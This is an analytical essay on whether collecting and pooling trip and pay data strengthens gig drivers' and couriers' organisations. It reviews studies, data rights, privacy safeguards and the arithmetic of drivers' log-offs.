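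## Does collecting data strengthen the drivers' organisations?

A drivers' organisation can lose a court case or a vote and still become stronger if it gains members who trust one another and will act together. Data work seems to have won some groups more attention from officials, reporters and other unions. There is much less evidence that it brings in members, and data work alone does little to make a company negotiate.

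Drivers' organisations hope that drivers who rarely meet will pool their records and find that others have the same problem. A union can then take the figures to people who ignored its anecdotes. The organisations also hope that other drivers will hear about the results, want to see their own figures, and join.

### Do drivers discover a shared problem?

App workers have few chances to compare experiences, and asking the company can feel risky. In Huck's *Gig workers are fighting back by surveilling their employers*, Deliveroo rider Lena says she wanted to know why her rates had changed but was scared of being fired if she pressed for an answer. She and other gig workers in Edinburgh started the Workers' Observatory to gather this information themselves. A group can ask about pay without singling out one rider as the complainant.

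In *Digital worker inquiry and the critical potential of participatory worker data science* (2023), Gallagher, Gregory and Karabaliev examined three initiatives by food delivery workers in Scotland. They use the term "worker data science" for the skills and methods that workers need to answer their own questions about an app. They conclude that it could help workers support one another and challenge some of the apps' hidden calculations. This is a weaker claim than saying that the initiatives built a larger or more active organisation. Cailean Gallagher coordinates the Observatory, so he has an interest in its success.

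For *‘You are you and the app. There’s nobody else.’* (2023), Stein, Vizgirda and colleagues asked five drivers and six couriers in Britain and the United States to design their own organisations for pooling data. They gave each participant a simplified list of the fifteen kinds of data Uber holds on drivers. Some participants saw pooling as a way out of isolation. One British driver thought the companies preferred drivers to be lonely, and an American driver wanted to know who the other drivers were.

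The participants disagreed about who should see which data. One courier would show union representatives two of the fifteen kinds of data and show other workers nothing, while one driver was willing to share everything. Another driver would share only with people working elsewhere, and another courier would share only with locals. Some feared losing an advantage. An American courier who had learned to predict the pay that his app concealed said this would be much harder to exploit if every driver had the data. A British courier pointed out that the best hours to work would no longer be the best once everyone knew them.

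These worries are reasonable, but they apply mainly to tips for earning more, since evidence of underpayment doesn't lose its value when other drivers have it. All but one of the participants were willing to share data about customers, such as cancellations and safety reports, so a union might do well to start with that data.

The study may make drivers look more divided than they are. Stein and colleagues met participants one at a time so that group pressure would not hide their differences. But this also gave participants no chance to change each other's minds, although one driver thought reluctant colleagues could be convinced. A sample of eleven people is too small to show how common each view is, and the designs were not built.

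Pooled records can also show that a problem doesn't affect all drivers. The Oxford audit, for example, found that a minority earned more after dynamic pricing began. A union that represents both drivers who gained and drivers who didn't needs to make demands that help them all, such as disclosure of the passenger's fare. Its members might find it harder to agree on a return to the old pay system.

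### Do officials and reporters take more notice?

Colorado's organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the FairFare reports showed "that there is a real problem and that this is credible research". They also thought the project was helping to build a "national narrative" about gig work. Some evidence supports this. The researchers were invited to present their results at several national gatherings of gig workers' groups, and a campaign video brought sign-ups from across the country and interest from union organisers in four other states.

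However, some of this attention went to the researchers rather than the union. The organiser who described the national narrative told the researchers, "I've heard your name in different circles". If officials trust the figures because a university produced them, the union may lose some of its new standing when the partnership ends.

In Scotland, Bella Caledonia's *The Workers' Observatory* (2021) cites The Ferret, an investigative news site, as an example of what workers' data can do. The Ferret reported that Deliveroo riders were making as little as £6 an hour and working 12-hour days. A figure like that gets a union's complaint into the news, though it describes the low end of riders' pay rather than the average. The Observatory's manifesto listed five demands, which went beyond data to include the right for workers to meet on their own terms and investigations into injuries.

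### Does a data service bring in members?

Stein's participants most often suggested using pooled data to raise their own income. A union might therefore attract drivers by showing them their real hourly pay. But commercial apps such as Gridwise already give drivers figures on their earnings, and drivers don't have to join an organisation to use them.

FairFare doesn't require membership either. By late November 2024, more than 500 drivers had contributed records, including 45 whom the Colorado union had recruited. The others came through publicity or other organisations, and Calacci and colleagues don't report how many of them joined a union as a result. Nobody seems to have measured whether a drivers' union gains or keeps more members after it starts collecting data.

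A data service can also attract drivers who use it but take no part in campaigns. In a study of British banking, Murphy and Cullinane distinguish unions whose members passively use services from those whose members take responsibility for campaigns. In the bank they studied, widespread anger about performance-management software pushed the union away from providing services and towards local campaigning, which gave it more influence over the software. A driver who links an account and looks at a chart once is only using a service, and the union still has to persuade that driver to come to a meeting.

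High turnover makes this harder. An Edinburgh courier writes in Scottish Left Review's *Observations on Gig Worker Organising* that affordable e-bikes have opened the work to many more people, and that there are always new faces on the streets. The Delhi courier project also lost contributors to turnover. A database helps with one effect of turnover, because a union can keep the records of people who leave, if they agree, and compare their pay with that of newcomers.

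Help after a dismissal may be a better reason to join a drivers' organisation than a chart of average pay. A driver who has lost an account needs someone to calculate the lost wages, perhaps with a tool such as FareShare, and argue the case. But a driver who wins reinstatement may then leave, so offering this help doesn't guarantee lasting members either.

### The case against relying on data rights

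Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024), in *What do data rights do for workers?*, reviewed union documents and interviewed officials from 15 British unions in 2021. Many officials saw uses for data rights, but the researchers argue that these rights are fully meaningful only where workers have a real say in how their workplace is run. Without that say, data rights may distract unions from building power and make oppressive software look legitimate. One official worried that by helping to govern a system, a union was "sort of sanctioning its use", but added that taking part might also give the union more control.

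Dencik and colleagues deliberately looked beyond the gig economy and chose unions partly through existing contacts. Many of those unions already negotiate with employers, which most drivers' groups cannot do. The study is therefore better evidence of what drivers lack than of how drivers' groups have used data.

In one of its examples, the Communication Workers Union let Royal Mail introduce a system that scans postal workers in and out, on condition that the company would not link the data to pay. The union could set that condition because Royal Mail negotiates with it. By contrast, Uber drivers who get their files may learn exactly how a new pay system has affected them, but only after Uber has introduced it, and Uber has no duty to bargain over the result.

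Data protection law also gives rights to individuals, while a union is mainly interested in what happens to a group. A driver can demand their own file but not the average for the city. *Confronting algorithmic management using subject access requests*, a study of food couriers in Switzerland, discusses the criticism that this individual focus undermines collective bargaining over algorithms. The problem may spread, since Dubal (2025) writes in *Data Laws at Work* that legislatures around the world frequently look to the EU when they draft digital rights for workers.

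Few drivers can obtain their data without help. The TUC (2025) told the government that unions report low awareness of data rights among workers, and that even workers who know of these rights often don't understand them. Those who do request their data may not trust the replies. Workers who donated their data to a project reported by the European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research doubted that the companies had sent everything. Most of them also wanted companies to collect, keep and share no more data than the service needed, so a union that asks such workers to give a copy to another organisation would need to explain why.

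#### Can unions overcome these problems?

Mass access requests partly answer the objection that data rights are individual. Worker Info Exchange combined data from 258 drivers' individual requests into an audit that none of them could have done alone. The TUC wants to make this easier through a right to "data reciprocity", which would let workers collect and combine workplace data. Its model bill would also give unions a right to receive data that an employer collects.

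Legal scholars have proposed using labour law for the same purpose. Shadmy (2025), in *Data-Driven Collective Rights*, argues that workers can use their existing labour rights to exercise data rights collectively. Abraha (2024), in *Bargaining over Workers’ Data Rights*, explains how unions and works councils can negotiate limits on particular technologies and help assess the risks to workers' data. Both proposals suit organisations that can already bargain, so they could help the new drivers' union in Massachusetts more than ADCU, which Uber does not recognise.

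Unions can also train their own specialists. Unite, a large British union, has negotiated for workplace technology representatives, similar to health and safety representatives. Simple tools, like the Oxford researchers' program for Worker Info Exchange, make a group less dependent on outsiders, though someone still has to update the tools when Uber changes its files.

The lack of bargaining power is harder to fix, but it is also a reason to use data rights. Dencik and colleagues acknowledge that these rights are useful where workers have no collective agreement, and cite the UK Supreme Court's refusal to give Deliveroo riders collective bargaining through a union. Even where agreements exist, they are not legally binding in Britain, and a postal union official complained that employers can abandon them when they no longer suit. Without data rights, a group like ADCU may have no formal rights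 to information.

### Who controls the evidence?

Academics, lawyers and foundations supply much of the skill and money. An Oxford research programme supported the pay audit. Worker Info Exchange received support from the Open Society Foundation, the Digital Freedom Fund, Trust for London and the Omidyar Network, and Mozilla paid for part of FairFare. A grant can pay for a tool that a small union could not afford, but the union has to find money to maintain it when the grant ends.

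Drivers take most of the risk in collecting data. Trip records show where and when someone worked, so patterns in them might identify a driver even without a name. One American driver in Stein's study feared that the app might quietly send fewer jobs to people who shared data. A British courier was less concerned because a company was already tracking him.

Drivers may also be tired of researchers. Stein and colleagues noticed weariness in online forums that researchers and companies had filled with recruitment notices. They add that a one-off session for a fixed payment looks uncomfortably like gig work. A lasting partnership with a union avoids some of these problems, since the union can turn down projects that don't help its members.

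Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their interest in overall patterns could have led them to different priorities from drivers who wanted to understand their individual data. They also note that a successful campaign could do harm if Uber responded by raising fares, closing some drivers' accounts to reduce waiting times, or leaving Britain. Researchers would lose little, but a new driver might lose a job. A union that campaigns against long waits therefore has to decide whether it also represents drivers Uber has just recruited.

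A group may also prefer a striking number to an accurate one. Worker Info Exchange's $1.6 billion estimate of drivers' losses and the Colorado organisers' preference for extreme rides are examples. This is understandable in a campaign, but a bad figure does more harm to a union that hopes to be more credible than its opponents. Researchers face temptations too, because they need to publish and to show funders that their work had an effect.

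### What safeguards do the projects use?

The two largest projects protect drivers in several ways.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate, used by Worker Info Exchange | Lets the group request and use a driver's data for advocacy and research | Drivers don't approve each campaign separately |
| Hidden identities, used by both projects | Keeps names away from trip records during analysis | Detailed journeys may still identify someone |
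| Deletion on request, used by FairFare | Removes a driver's records immediately and ends their participation | It cannot withdraw an average that others have already quoted |
| Published code, used by both projects | Lets critics check the calculations | It doesn't settle which results a campaign uses |

FairFare's security measures also limit the union's control over the data. Individual drivers can see only their own records, and the researchers don't share the key to the full database with anyone outside their team. This protects drivers if a union official leaves or loses a laptop. But the union has to ask the researchers for each new analysis, and it would struggle to check the results. Calacci and colleagues report that organisers want to do more research of their own, such as comparing pay in states with and without new laws.

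In a data trust, drivers would place their records with trustees who have a legal duty to act in the drivers' interests, and the trustees would decide who could use the records. Researchers, unions and law firms could all apply on the same terms. Drivers would still need a way to choose and remove the trustees. Worker Info Exchange's early access requests in Amsterdam aimed to create such a trust.

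Stein and colleagues favour many small data organisations over one central trust because their participants disagreed so much about sharing data. Small organisations would give drivers more choice but produce weaker evidence. If the 258 drivers in the Oxford audit had split into ten equal groups, each would have had about 26 members, roughly the size of the Newcastle sample. As a compromise, each group could set its own rules and contribute anonymous totals to a national figure. Several participants said they would share some data if it was anonymous.

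### Data work compared with strikes and log-offs

In *Notes Toward a Digital Worker Inquiry*, Brophy and Delfanti draw on interviews with organisers in ride-hailing and other industries. They argue that research should come out of workers' struggles and lead to further organising, rather than only document exploitation. By that standard, an audit that gets press coverage falls short if it leaves drivers no more able to act together.

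Brahim Ben Ali's campaign in France combined protest with data work. His union's nationwide protests in 2019 put immediate public pressure on Uber, but they needed many drivers at once and made the organisers visible. The complaint that followed, which led to Uber's Dutch fines, needed far fewer people and could continue after Ben Ali had lost his account. But it took years, and none of the money from the fines will go to drivers. There is no sign that either the protests or the complaint raised French drivers' pay. But the protests may have made the complaint possible, because the union was already in contact with drivers willing to challenge Uber.

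A log-off, in which drivers turn off the app together, is the closest thing they have to a strike, but the drivers who stay on may be able to cover the work. Drivers in the Oxford audit were busy for only about 53% of their logged-in time, so 100 of them did the work of 53 constantly busy drivers. If 30 logged off, the remaining 70 could in principle still carry every passenger. They would be busy 76% of the time, and their hourly pay would rise from about £19 to £27 if each trip paid the same.

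Waiting drivers therefore protect Uber against a small log-off, and drivers who keep working earn 43% more. In this simple example, 47 of the 100 drivers would have to log off before Uber ran out of free drivers. Passengers would probably notice sooner, because the nearest free car would be further away.

Trip records could help a union choose a better time for a log-off. Suppose that late on Friday nights 85 of every 100 drivers are busy. If 20 logged off, the other 80 would have to do the work of 85, and some passengers would have to wait or go without. But the remaining drivers would have no waiting time, and Uber could offer them even more to stay. The 20 would have to trust that enough of their colleagues would turn the money down.
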